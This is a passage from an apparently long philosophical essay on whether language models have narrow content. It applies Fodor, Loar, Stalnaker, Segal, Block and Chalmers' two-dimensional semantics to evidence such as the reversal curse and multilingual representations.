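The elm case is also different for language models. A model trained on field guides can describe how the leaves of elms and beeches differ, which Putnam couldn't do. But without a search tool or a camera, it can't arrange to find out whether a particular tree is an elm or a beech. If botanists are only instruments, as Fodor said, then most of a text-only model's links to trees run through instruments it can no longer consult, since the botanists' part ended when they wrote the training text.

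This creates a problem for his preferred version of information. Oscar would say "water" in front of water, but a text-only model produces "water" in response to other text, and that text's link to lakes and taps depends on the people who write it. An accidental copy of the trained model would respond to every prompt in the same way, so it would have the same content on that version. Both would need writers to connect their words with water, and the copy's content would be about lakes only because its users write about lakes.

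### Facts that work in one direction

Fodor's defence of wide content depends most heavily on Frege cases being rare and unsystematic. Language models have a well-known failure that looks similar and is highly systematic. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 could supply the name for a description about 97% of the time, but it could almost never supply the description for a name. When the sentences put the name first, it failed to supply the name for a description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

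"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. Whether a model can use a fact in both directions therefore depends on whether the fact is in the prompt or only in the weights.

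Edits to a model's weights can produce the same pattern. Ma and colleagues (2023) tested methods for changing a single fact without retraining the whole model. The edited models did well on questions in the direction of the edit and very badly on the reverse questions. For example, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may not include it in a list of Rome's sights.

Those models are old, but more recent work has found the same weakness in how models learn from further training. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same invented information either in the prompt or as extra training, and the models generally drew reversals and other simple inferences more flexibly from the prompt. Extra training did sometimes produce reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge, and adding written-out inferences to the training data also helped.

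Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, proposed an explanation of reversal failures that is close to Fodor's subject. They conjecture that transformers fail partly because they represent the same thing inconsistently, depending on its role in a fact. A model would then have two unlinked representations of the same composer, one for reading about the composer and one for naming the composer. Their experiments supported this conjecture, and they designed a different kind of network that could learn reversals without reversed training data.

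### Two names or a missing fact?

Some reversal failures may not be Frege cases. Aydede and Robbins say that someone is in Oedipus's position if she has two concepts of one thing, doesn't know they are of the same thing, and is apt to act on this incomplete information in ways that spoil her plans. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may be able to retrieve almost no information from her name. It then lacks a second concept of her, and we can call the failure missing information. Similarly, a child who can recite the alphabet forwards may not know which letter comes before Q, but she doesn't have two ways of thinking of P.

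A researcher can tell these possibilities apart by testing what the model can do with each name, whether it accepts that the names belong to one person, and what happens when it learns something new about that person under one of the names.

| What the tests find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model has many facts under "Mark Twain" and none under "Samuel Clemens" | Missing information |
| It has facts under both names but treats them as two people | Two modes of presentation, as with Oedipus |
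| It says that Twain is Clemens, but a new fact learned under "Twain" does not affect its answers about "Clemens" | Two stores of information that the model has not joined |

A model could output "Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain" and still answer the next question about Clemens from a separate set of associations. Oedipus's story has no close parallel, because once he learned who Jocasta was, everything he knew about his mother applied to his wife. If the model first wrote out the identity and the relevant fact about Twain, it could probably reach the right answer, because both would be in its context. So a model could have two modes of presentation for Twain in its weights and behave as if it had one whenever it reasoned in writing. Whether it counts as a Frege case depends on whether we are describing the weights or a particular run.

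It is also less clear which symbol a language model is using than Fodor's account requires. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are easy to tell apart because they are different token sequences. Peter's case is harder because "Paderewski" gives the network the same tokens in an article about concerts and in one about the Polish government. The activations differ, but they differ a little in every new sentence, and a symbol that changed with every sentence would be useless for explanation. Schneider's principle is easier to apply because a researcher can teach the model something about the pianist and check whether it carries over to the statesman, without first deciding how many symbols there are.

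Facts learned by further training are therefore a serious problem for Fodor's defence. It assumes that exceptions are unsystematic, but an engineer can predict these failures from the word order of the training text. People also have a reason to find out who is who, because mistakes about identity spoil their plans. Training a model to predict the next token does much less to make it learn identities. Where text often mentions both names together, linking them improves prediction, but elsewhere there may be nothing to correct the model. To explain a model's answers, a theorist has to mention how the model represents a thing as well as which thing it is. By Fodor's standards, this difference in representation could still be a matter of form. Chalmers would instead say that the two representations have different primary intensions.

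### Pierre and multilingual models

Pierre learned French and English separately, and a multilingual model also gets much of its French and English from separate texts. For common concepts, though, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have a single representation that several languages can reach, rather than separate ones like Pierre's for Londres and London. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found the model using the same features across languages, as described earlier. When they had it give the opposite of "small", they could change the concept without changing the language of the answer. In this respect the model is like someone who, unlike Pierre, realised early on that Londres is London.

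A model may still be unable to use in one language what it learned in another. Goldman and colleagues (2025) built the *ECLeKTic* test from facts that had a Wikipedia article in one language but no equivalent article in others. Leading models often failed to answer questions in the other languages, even when they did well in the language of the original article. This poor transfer of rare facts is compatible with the shared features for "small", because a model can have one representation of cheese and still store a particular fact about it in a form it can retrieve only when asked in English.

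Editing a model's weights would be a good way to tell whether it has one representation of cheese or two. Suppose an engineer changes the weights so that the model completes "Cheese is made from" with "rice", and then asks it in French what "fromage" is made from. If the answer is still milk, the model might have two unconnected representations of cheese, or the edit might have changed only the path from the English word to its answer. She could look for features that respond to both words and alter those instead. If altering them changed the answers in both languages, the model would have one representation of cheese, which the first edit missed.

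## Can narrow content have truth conditions of its own?

An engineer who establishes that a model has one representation for "cheese" and "fromage" still doesn't know what it represents. Fodor's function from contexts to truth conditions wouldn't tell her, since it yields something true or false only when given a context. Brian Loar and Gabriel Segal wanted contents that all exact duplicates share and that are true or false as they stand. So did the philosophers who tried to replace "water" with a description. Ned Block's theory of conceptual role, which some researchers have applied to language models, makes content narrow but doesn't give it truth conditions.

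### Paul's two kinds of cat

Loar argued in 1988 that a belief has both a social content and a psychological content. The social content is what the that-clause expresses in a report such as "Paul believes that cats have tails", where the words have the meanings our community gives them. The psychological content is how the believer conceives of things, and Loar thought that only psychological content explains what the believer does.

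Loar's example, as Pitt tells it in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, is a man called Paul who wrongly thinks that "cat" names two kinds of animal. Paul has a separate concept for each kind, and nobody around him knows this. Suppose he believes that one kind has tails and the other doesn't. Then it is true to report that Paul believes that cats have tails, and also that he believes that cats do not have tails. Loar denied that Paul is irrational, because the two beliefs play separate parts in his thinking. So the same word in two true reports can stand for two different conceptions. Loar added that "we lack forms of words conventionally designed for reporting personal conceivings".

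A conception can still be right or wrong. Loar called the conditions that would make it right "realization conditions", and Davies (2009) describes them as "context-indeterminate" in *Narrow content in the philosophy of mind*. Roughly, they are the ways the world could be if things were as the thinker takes them to be, whichever planet the thinker is on. Suppose a hiker finds a page of a chatbot's advice that reads "Carry extra water, because the springs dry up in August." She knows what would make this good advice even if she doesn't know whether the page came from Earth or Twin Earth, and so can't say whether it concerns H2O or XYZ.

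Loar also argued from introspection. It seems that Oscar should be able to tell, by reflecting, whether two of his thoughts have the same content. Yet if he settled on Twin Earth, he would not notice the slow change in his "water" thoughts that Burge predicts. Loar concluded that the content Oscar can inspect is narrow. Burge replied that Oscar always knows what he is thinking but cannot compare contents across time by introspection. Either way, the argument is little help with language models, because it assumes an ability to inspect one's own thoughts that they may not have.

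Pitt is also an internalist, but he objects to two parts of Loar's account. He argues that if a conception consists in what someone thinks, then that person thinks some proposition, and a that-clause should be able to express it. McKinsey similarly holds that a that-clause made up entirely of words with narrow meanings does report narrow content. Pitt also objects that a single belief can have two contradictory contents on Loar's account. In his version of the story, Paul thinks that some "cats" are giant salamanders that imitate cats. He mutters "There's that cat again", and his aunt Lydia reports that he believes there is a cat next door. According to the social content of Paul's belief, the animal is a mammal, but according to its psychological content, the animal is an amphibian. Loar could reply that Paul reasons only with the psychological content, so he never has to reconcile the two.

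### Stalnaker's reply

Robert Stalnaker (1990) agreed with Loar that we must distinguish the world according to Pierre, who thinks Londres is pretty and London is not, from what our English sentences about Pierre's beliefs express. But he denied that the world according to Pierre is narrow. He doubted that belief states are "any less causally and socially infected than the language in which beliefs are ascribed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If Pierre thinks of Londres as the pretty city in his schoolbook, for example, his conception already involves a particular book and whatever its author was writing about. These connections remain even if we remove the public word "London" from the report.

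Frank Jackson answered Stalnaker's doubts about narrow content in 2003. An internalist can answer that "infected" covers two different things. A state's surroundings may have caused it, or they may be part of what makes it the state it is. A burn from a lamp can be identical to a sunburn, and just as red, but it is not a sunburn because the sun didn't cause it. Nobody disputes that text written on Earth caused a trained model's weights. Narrow content requires only that a duplicate without that history would take the world to be the same way, just as the lamp burn is red without the sun. Stalnaker needs the stronger claim that taking the world to be some way requires a particular history, as being a sunburn does.

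The two sides disagree about the accidental copy. Suppose its state for "water" is active while it processes a question about lakes. On Loar's account, if the trained model conceives of water in some way, so does the copy, and their conceptions would be correct in the same circumstances. Loar grounded psychological content in felt experience, though, so he might have denied that either network has such content. On Stalnaker's account, the copy may have no conception of anything. Both sides agree on every weight, so inspecting the weights can't settle the disagreement.

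### Ghosts and phlogiston

Segal thinks that ordinary content, the kind we report with that-clauses, is already narrow, so he sees no need for a second kind. On Putnam's account, the substance in the lakes determines which kind of thing "water" names. But people have also had concepts of ghosts and of phlogiston, the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought left things when they burned. Neither exists, so the environment contains no kind for these concepts to name. The chemists still reasoned about phlogiston and designed experiments to study it, and they would have done the same if it had existed. Segal infers that a concept of a kind can have content that does not depend on the environment, and he suspects that the concept of water has content of this sort too.

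The last step is the weakest, because an externalist can say that "water" gets its content from lakes and "phlogiston" gets its content in some other way, perhaps from the theory that introduced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Segal takes the argument to rule out only the view that thoughts about kinds have wide content alone. He has separate arguments against theories that, like Loar's, give a belief two contents.

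The argument applies to a language model trained only on chemistry written before 1770. Its training text would present both "water" and "phlogiston" as names of substances that enter and leave bodies, and its weights need not indicate that only one of them exists. On Segal's view, the model's states for the two words could have the same sort of content, and its weights could determine that content. If a word's reference depends on its history, "water" refers and "phlogiston" doesn't, but an externalist still has to explain why "phlogiston" has any meaning.

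Segal answered Burge's arthritis example by saying that the patient has a different concept, which English has no word for. Pitt supports Segal by questioning Burge's assumption that a natural way to report someone's belief is literally true unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Pitt thinks the patient's confusion about arthritis is such a reason. But Burge's 1986 example is harder to answer this way. A man, whom Pitt calls Andy, knows that sofas are by definition pieces of furniture and uses the word well. Misleading evidence then convinces him that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and he announces that they are not furniture. Andy didn't misunderstand the word, so it is less plausible that he has a different concept. He seems to have the ordinary concept and a strange theory about sofas.

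### The clear liquid around here

If English has no word for the patient's concept, a philosopher could try to describe it. Description theories do this for every concept. For Oscar, "water" might amount to "the clear, colourless, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here". His twin has the same description, which fits H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam noted that "around here" is necessary, because without it the description would fit the liquid on both planets. With those words included, the thought that water is wet has truth conditions. It is true if the liquid that fits the description is wet.

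But the words in the description may also be wide. In some other community, "liquid" might apply to very fine powders. If so, Oscar could have a duplicate there who has no beliefs about liquids. We could replace "liquid" with a description, perhaps "stuff that flows and takes the shape of its container", but "container" may be wide too, and so on. Burge's examples suggest that wide words are very common, so we may not have enough narrow words to complete the description.

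Curtis Brown (1992) turned this regress into a method, which starts with everything Oscar believes and subtracts whatever some duplicate of Oscar would not believe. On Twin Earth, Oscar's duplicate doesn't believe that water is wet, but he does believe that the colourless liquid called "water" is wet. Only duplicates in stranger places, such as the community with the powders, lack the second belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests treating narrowness as a matter of degree, so that a content is narrower the further one has to go to find a duplicate who lacks it. This is useful, but it gives up on content that every possible duplicate shares.

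For people, the regress might end in how things look and feel. For a text-only model it can't end there, because each word in a description leads only to more words. A description can still mention the word itself, as in "the stuff called 'water'". Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* gives an example that shows why a description theorist might need descriptions of this kind. Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in a one-sentence article, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, although his only substantial description fits Gödel.

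So the description would have to be something like "the man the article was about". Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke, point out that even "the man his contemporaries called Peano" could fail, because both men might have got their present names only after their deaths. For a model, the equivalent is "whatever the writers of my training text called 'water'". This description has truth conditions, but we learn almost nothing about the model from it. The model's descriptions of elms and beeches, for example, would differ only in the quoted word.

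A fuller description gives odd results for copies. An accidental copy on a server on Earth would refer to H2O with "water", because H2O is the clear liquid in the lakes there. If someone shipped the server to Twin Earth, the word would refer to XYZ on arrival. The weights fix a model's outputs, and a researcher could use those outputs to find out which descriptions the model associates with "water". But the weights don't fix which of those descriptions, if any, the word's referent has to satisfy.

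### What makes a symbol mean "and"

If every description leads back to other words, perhaps meaning consists of the links among words. In 1986 Block proposed that the narrow content of a representation is its conceptual role, which is the part it plays in reasoning and decisions between sensory input and action.

The standard example is a mental symbol, written \*, that joins two sentences. Suppose three things are true of a thinker:

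1. If she believes P and believes Q, she is likely to come to believe P\*Q.
2. If she believes P\*Q, she is likely to come to believe P.
3. If she believes P\*Q, she is likely to come to believe Q.

Suppose someone who believes that it is raining and that it is cold tends to form the belief "it is raining \* it is cold", and can infer either part from it. We can reasonably conclude that \* means "and" for her, whatever it looks like in her brain. Any exact duplicate of her would make the same transitions, so this content is narrow.

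Even the case of "and" has difficulties. The three conditions resemble the rules for "and" in a logic textbook, but they describe the inferences somebody makes rather than the inferences that are allowed. A historian who believes every sentence in her long book may still doubt that all of them are true together, so she doesn't follow the first condition, but she still means "and" by "and". Logicians also usually explain the rules by the meaning of "and", which a truth table gives, so it may be backwards to explain the meaning by the rules. Finally, "and" only joins sentences, whereas "water" is supposed to be about something.

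We can work out the truth table for "and" from its conceptual role, but we can't work out the truth conditions of beliefs involving "water" this way, because Oscar and his twin share the role of "water" but think about different liquids. A belief's role determines what follows from it, but not what would make it true. Block asked "is narrow content really content?" and left the question open, though he held that conceptual role helps to determine content.

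His other worry was holism, the consequence that each concept's meaning depends on nearly all the others. If Oscar learns that water expands when it freezes, he can infer that a frozen pipe may burst. If every inference counts towards a concept's role, his concepts of water, ice and pipes have all changed. We would normally say that he has learned something about water, but conceptual role theorists have trouble distinguishing this from a change of meaning.

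The problem is worse for networks because each step of training slightly changes a great many weights, so two versions of a model saved a minute apart would differ in some of their inferences about water. If sameness of content requires identical inferential roles, the word "water" would have a different content in each version. That content would be narrow, since exact duplicates would share it, but hardly any other systems would. To avoid this, a theorist has to choose which inferences matter to content or require only similar roles.

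### Postage stamps and octopuses

Block had human thinkers in mind, but Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, applied the theory to language models in reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people's messages. It could learn to use "coconut" well in conversation but couldn't pick out a coconut. They concluded that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

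Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning often doesn't depend on reference. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and we can understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist. We can also imagine postage stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. Nobody learned the term by considering all these cases. The stamps share a role: someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get it delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, we knew at once that people could buy stamps with them, because the meaning of "stamp" depends on the meaning of "payment".

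On this view, we can find out what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture or training data. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2021 showing that a model trained on text had recovered much of the structure of human colour space, meaning which colours are close to which. Given a few examples that tied words to actual colours, language models could match the rest of their structure to the real one. This supports the claim that text carries information about conceptual roles. But the roles leave out the connection to actual colours, which the models needed the examples to make.

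*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that roles are not enough to fix meaning even for "and". An AND-gate, an electronic component, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. This matches the structure of the rules for "and", but 1 and 0 may stand for high and low voltage, or for a bright and a dim lamp. A symbol with this structure means "and" only if the things it joins can be true or false, so its role can't be the original source of meaning in the system. The best reply in defense of Block's theory is that it concerns roles in reasoning, and an AND-gate doesn't reason. That is fair, but it leaves open whether a language model reasons or only does something with the same structure.

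Their second example generalises Twin Earth to English\*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. They argue that if its speakers produced text with the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on it would plausibly learn exactly the same weights. It is less clear how different the meanings could be. People write "the river flooded after the rain" for a reason, and speakers of English\* would need some reason to write the same words just as often in the same places. The things they write about would probably have to be related to each other much as rivers, floods and rain are. So the roles would rule out some subject matters without singling one out.

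The weights determine more of a state's content on the conceptual-role account than on any of the others. A model's state for "water" gets its content from its links to the states for "river", "thirst", "wet" and so on. The weights, together with the code and the tokenizer, fix those links, so the twin models and the accidental copy have all the same ones. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. They say that people revised the reference of "water" when they discovered its chemical composition. Mandelkern and Linzen think it is obviously wrong to say that the meaning changed, because scientists discovered what water was, and the word had referred to H2O all along.

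### Externalists and internalists on "Peano"

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that language models do best at capturing links between words, but deny that such links fix reference, since people on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences about "water" while referring to different substances. They think a model's reference depends on whether it belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the word goes back to the thing itself, though they don't claim to have proved that models do belong to one. A speaker may also need to intend to use the word as her community does. Children manage this without thinking about linguistic communities, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have something similar.

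Hattangadi and Schoubye think a model couldn't take on a word's reference from a community of speakers. They quote Kripke, who pointed out that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he has not kept the name's old reference. So contact with a community is not enough, and the speaker must also intend to defer to it. One of their reasons for denying that models have such intentions is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the list of numbers the model starts from, because in later layers the activations depend on the surrounding words. Their point does hold for a sentence like "A bat is stuck in the window" with no context, where a person who said it would normally have one kind of bat in mind.

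Baggio and Murphy reply as internalists. They accept that Luke says something false, but only according to our own mental models of the world. They treat words as something like instructions to a person's systems for thinking and planning, and they trace the history of "democracy" back to concepts, not to a thing. Even when there is an event to refer to, they doubt that it explains what we say. Suppose John and James are chasing each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. Both could be true, yet no single event can be both skilful and unskilful. They conclude that such sentences reflect how people think about events. An externalist could answer that there are two chases, one by each man.

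Their most important point for narrow content is meta-internalism, a view they take from Cohnitz and Haukioja (2013). Suppose that "water" does refer to H2O because of what the lakes contain. Something still has to explain why the reference of "water" depends on a hidden nature when the reference of "stamp" doesn't. The contents of the lakes can't explain this, and meta-internalists say that the speaker's own mental states do. Putnam's account already included such a state, Oscar's intention to name whatever is the same liquid. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly observes that inherited history can connect a model's words to earlier human uses but leaves something "underdescribed".

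Baggio and Murphy deny that this helps current models, which in their view lack the cognitive systems that give words their meaning. They offer little support for this claim, which can be partly tested. Suppose a prompt states that chemists were wrong and that the liquid in the lakes has always been XYZ. One network might output that water is XYZ, and another that the lakes contain no water. The first network seems to treat "water" as a name for whatever fills the lakes, and the second as a name for H2O, wherever it is. An accidental copy of either network would produce the same output as the original. So the weights might determine which rule a network follows for "water", even though the liquid that rule picks out depends on the planet its training text came from.

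## How does Chalmers' two-dimensional semantics define an internal content?

*The Components of Content* (Chalmers 2002) defines narrow content by what a thinker should conclude in cases like the following. Suppose we learned that chemists had made a mistake, and that the liquid in the lakes is and always has been XYZ. Most of us would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. Oscar and his twin would both draw this conclusion from that information, without needing to do an experiment.

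### Ways the world could turn out

We know something a priori, such as 2 + 2 = 4, if we can justify it by reasoning alone, without relying on experience. Chalmers calls a thought epistemically necessary if some possible course of reasoning would justify it a priori and conclusively, as a proof does. Weaker support is not enough, since a false conjecture about numbers might hold in the first billion cases checked. A thought is epistemically possible if no such reasoning could rule it out. "Water is XYZ" is epistemically possible because, although it is false, nobody could discover this without doing some chemistry, whereas reasoning alone rules out "2 + 2 = 5".

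Chalmers' epistemic possibility is looser than the everyday sense of "possible". When a chemist says a sample is possibly contaminated, she means that nothing she knows rules it out. Chalmers sets aside everything anyone has learned from experience, so in his sense it is epistemically possible that the Moon is made of cheese.

A scenario is a maximally specific way the world could be that reasoning alone cannot rule out. The thought that water is XYZ leaves nearly everything else open, such as how deep the lakes are. If we settle every such detail without an a priori contradiction, we have a scenario. Someone who had learned nothing from experience would have to leave every scenario open, and each belief she acquired would narrow the range.

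For most purposes, Chalmers represents a scenario as a possible world with one individual and one time marked as its centre. The centre is needed because even with a complete description of a universe containing both Earth and Twin Earth, Oscar could not work out whether water is H2O, because he would not know which planet he was on. To accept a scenario as actual is to suppose that the world matches the scenario, that you are the marked individual, and that the marked time is now.

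A thought endorses a scenario if someone who accepted the scenario as actual should, after ideal reasoning, accept the thought. It excludes the scenario if she should reject the thought. The thought's primary intension, which Chalmers also calls its epistemic intension, is the function that gives "true" for the scenarios the thought endorses and "false" for those it excludes. Vague thoughts may have no value in some scenarios. For example, even a full description of a man may not settle whether he is tall.

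The primary intension of the thought "I am a philosopher" is true in exactly those scenarios that have a philosopher at the centre, including one centred on Immanuel Kant. Chalmers knows that he is not Kant, but he knows it from experience, so the Kant scenario is epistemically possible for him. If he accepted that scenario as actual, he should conclude that he is a philosopher.

The wording of a scenario can affect the result. If the XYZ scenario were described using the sentence "XYZ is not water", anyone who accepted the description would have to deny that water is XYZ. Chalmers therefore allows only neutral terms, roughly those for which nobody can construct a Twin Earth example, plus words such as "I" and "now" to locate the centre. This excludes "water", "arthritis" and most names. The description has to say that a liquid with a certain molecular structure fills the lakes, and let the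 thinker work out whether that liquid is water.

### "Water is H2O" in two dimensions

Suppose that one scenario has Oscar at its centre and H2O in the lakes around him, and another has his twin at its centre and XYZ in the lakes. If Oscar accepts the first scenario as actual, he should conclude that water is H2O, but if he accepts the second, he should conclude that water is XYZ and not H2O. The primary intension of "water is H2O" is therefore true in the first scenario and false in the second, so it is contingent.

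To find the secondary intension, we instead take it as settled that the lakes really contain H2O, and ask what would have been true if they had contained XYZ. According to Putnam and Saul Kripke, the stuff in the lakes would then have been a liquid that only resembled water, and water would still have been H2O. Chalmers accepts this for the sake of discussion, though he does not think it obvious. So the secondary intension of "water is H2O" is true in every possible world, which makes the sentence necessary.

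| "Water is H2O", judged at | World with H2O in the lakes | World with XYZ in the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| The world taken as actual (primary intension) | True | False |
| The world taken as counterfactual (secondary intension) | True | True |

The difference shows up in English conditionals. "If the lakes are full of XYZ, then water is XYZ" seems right. "If the lakes had been full of XYZ, then water would have been XYZ" seems wrong, if Putnam and Kripke are correct. Both sentences describe the same lakes, but we judge the second while holding fixed what we know about the lakes in our own world.

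The secondary intension depends on the primary intension and on how the world actually is. On Earth, the primary intension of the concept of water picks out H2O, so the secondary intension picks out H2O in every possible world. On Twin Earth, the same primary intension picks out XYZ, so the secondary intension picks out XYZ in every possible world. Other concepts, such as "circular" and "the inventor of the zip", apply to whatever fits them in each world, so their two intensions are nearly the same.

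A thought can have two sets of truth conditions without being both true and false, because its two intensions always give the same truth value at the actual world. They can differ only at other possible worlds.

### The link to the a priori

Chalmers (2004) wanted to restore a "golden triangle" of connections between meaning, reason and possibility, which Kripke had broken. Frege tied meaning to reason by proposing that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus, have different senses, since it takes astronomy to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Rudolf Carnap tied meaning to possibility by proposing that two expressions have the same intension if they necessarily apply to the same things. Kant had already tied possibility to reason by holding that the necessary truths are exactly those we can know a priori. If all three were right, Carnap's intensions would distinguish expressions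 much as Frege's senses do. But Kripke argued that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is necessary, because Venus could not have been a different planet from itself, even though nobody could know it a priori. The two names then have the same Carnapian intension, so these intensions don't capture the difference Frege noticed.

The primary intension is supposed to bring it back. The thesis that Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, calls crucial is that a sentence, as someone uses it, is a priori exactly when its primary intension is true in every scenario. A sentence is necessary exactly when its secondary intension is true in every possible world. This leaves room for sentences that are one but not the other:

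| Sentence | Primary intension | Secondary intension | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | True in every scenario | True in every world | A priori and necessary |
| Water is H2O | False in some scenarios | True in every world | Necessary but not a priori |
| If anyone invented the zip, Julius did | True in every scenario | False in some worlds | A priori but not necessary |
| There is water in the pool | False in some scenarios | False in some worlds | Neither |

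The third sentence comes from Gareth Evans, who stipulated that "Julius" names whoever invented the zip. Given the stipulation, we know without any research that Julius invented the zip if anyone did. But someone else might have invented it, and that person would not have been Julius.

One half of the thesis is easy to support, because no scenario can conflict with a sentence that reasoning alone establishes. For the other half, if reasoning alone does not establish a sentence, its negation is epistemically possible, and filling in the details should give us a scenario in which the sentence is false. This requires a scenario for every epistemic possibility. Some theists would say that there is no scenario in which God does not exist, because they hold that God exists in every possible world although nobody can prove it a priori. Chalmers doubts that there are necessities of this kind, but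 he also offers a second way to build scenarios, out of the largest sets of sentences that reasoning cannot show to be inconsistent. There would then be a scenario without God even if there were no possible world without God.

A drawback of the thesis is that all a priori truths of mathematics have the same primary intension, because they are true in every scenario. "2 + 2 = 4" therefore has the same primary intension as a theorem that took centuries to prove. Chalmers proposes to distinguish the two sentences by also counting the intensions of their parts, which differ, and the way the parts fit together.

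### A world with no thinkers

The primary intension closely resembles Stalnaker's diagonal proposition, but every context on the diagonal has to contain the thought, which may mean something else there. Chalmers points out that even "1 + 1 = 2" is false somewhere on the diagonal, because people could have used "1" for the number 3 and "2" for the number 7. So we cannot use diagonal propositions to determine what is a priori. A primary intension depends only on the thought the thinker actually has, regardless of what anyone in the scenario means by "1" or whether anyone exists there to use it.

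The clearest case is the thought that someone is thinking. Take a scenario that contains no thoughts, centred, say, on a stone. If you accepted this scenario as actual, you should reject the thought, so its primary intension is false there, whereas its diagonal proposition has no value. The scenario conflicts with something we know from experience, as the XYZ scenario does, but not with anything we know a priori. Anyone who considered it would be thinking, and so might seem unable to accept it seriously, but we know that there are thoughts by noticing our own, which counts as a kind of experience.

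Likewise, when a language model outputs the sentence "there are no neural networks", the sentence is false everywhere on its diagonal, but its primary intension, if it has one, is true in every scenario without neural networks.

This also gives Chalmers an answer to Block and Stalnaker, who asked what must stay the same for a thought in another context to count as the same thought. He replies that the question does not arise, because we never look for a copy of the thought in the other scenario. For a network, we would not need to decide how closely a differently trained model must resemble this one.

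### Scrutability

A thought has a primary intension only if, for each scenario, there is an answer to whether the thinker should accept the thought. Scrutability, the thesis that ideal reasoning could settle any truth from a limited base of truths, gives a reason to expect such answers. For example, once we know enough about how the liquids around us look, behave and are composed, and where they are, we can work out that water is H2O without further experiments. With different information, we could have worked out that water was XYZ.

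If the base could include "water is H2O", the thesis would be trivial, so the base must do without the word "water" and its relatives. In 2001, Chalmers and Frank Jackson argued that four kinds of truth are enough:

- Microphysical truths describe the basic particles and fields and the laws they follow.
- Phenomenal truths describe conscious experiences, such as how the liquid in a glass looks and tastes to the person drinking it.
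- Indexical truths say which individual is "I" and which time is "now".
- A "that's all" truth says that the world contains nothing beyond what the rest of the base implies.

To settle whether there is water in Oscar's pool, we would use the first two kinds to find out which stuff is clear and drinkable, and the third to find out which of that stuff is near Oscar. We need the fourth for truths such as "there are no ghosts", because a list of particles and experiences doesn't rule out things that aren't on it.

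Chalmers' two-dimensional account can use a different base from this one, provided its vocabulary is neutral and, together with words such as "I" and "now", rich enough to settle everything else. He leaves open how small this vocabulary could be.

No human being could read a complete description of a world, let alone reason from it. Chalmers suggests imagining a thinker helped by a supercomputer that stores the description and does the calculations. What counts is what she would be justified in concluding with such help, even if in practice she would get confused or give up. (How to apply this to a network that reasons badly is a further question.)

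Scrutability also means that the account does not need the definitions that description theorists struggled to find. One of Kripke's arguments against them uses a case in which a man called Schmidt proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and a man called Gödel stole the proof. If we discovered this, we would conclude that Gödel was a thief, not that Schmidt was Gödel. Kripke's example shows that "Gödel" does not mean "the person who proved the theorem". For Chalmers, it also shows that the name's primary intension picks out the thief in that scenario. Someone can have the concept without being able to describe Gödel at all, provided there are facts about what she should conclude when she learns more. We can usually give a rough description of a primary intension, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around here" for "water", but we can usually also find a scenario in which the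 description and the intension pick out different things.

### Pierre, Oedipus and Bill Smith

Two concepts have the same primary intension exactly when reasoning alone could show that they apply to the same thing. In a Frege case it could not, so the thinker's two concepts have different primary intensions. "Hesperus" picks out roughly the bright object in the evening sky around the centre of a scenario, and "Phosphorus" picks out the one in the morning sky. These are different bodies in many scenarios, so "Hesperus is Phosphorus" has a contingent primary intension, although its secondary intension is necessary.

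Pierre's two beliefs are compatible in the same way, even though their secondary intensions contradict each other. Chalmers describes a scenario in which "Londres" names a beautiful city far away, perhaps in India, and the person at the centre lives in an ugly city called "London". Pierre is wrong to think he lives in such a world, but he is not irrational to hold both beliefs, because both are true in that scenario.

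The same treatment works for Oedipus. In some scenarios, the woman he is about to marry and the woman who gave birth to him are two different people, and all his beliefs and plans are consistent with those scenarios. Once we state the ordinary law about wanting and trying in terms of primary intensions, it applies to him, so he is not the exception that Fodor took him for. His two concepts differ in what they represent as well as in the form of their symbols.

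So people can use a word correctly and still differ in its primary intension. In Chalmers' example, Bill Smith's wife uses "Bill Smith" and "William Smith" interchangeably, while a colleague knows the two names from different settings and does not know that they belong to one man. The primary intensions of the names are the same for the wife and different for the colleague. Chalmers therefore assigns primary intensions to particular thoughts and uses of words, and does not claim that they are part of what a word means in English.

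Chalmers proposes that the belief report "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true if Pierre has a belief whose parts have the right secondary intensions and whose primary intension is of an appropriate kind. Which kinds are appropriate depends on the conversation, so the report can be true even if Pierre thinks of London very differently from the speaker.

### Why duplicates share it

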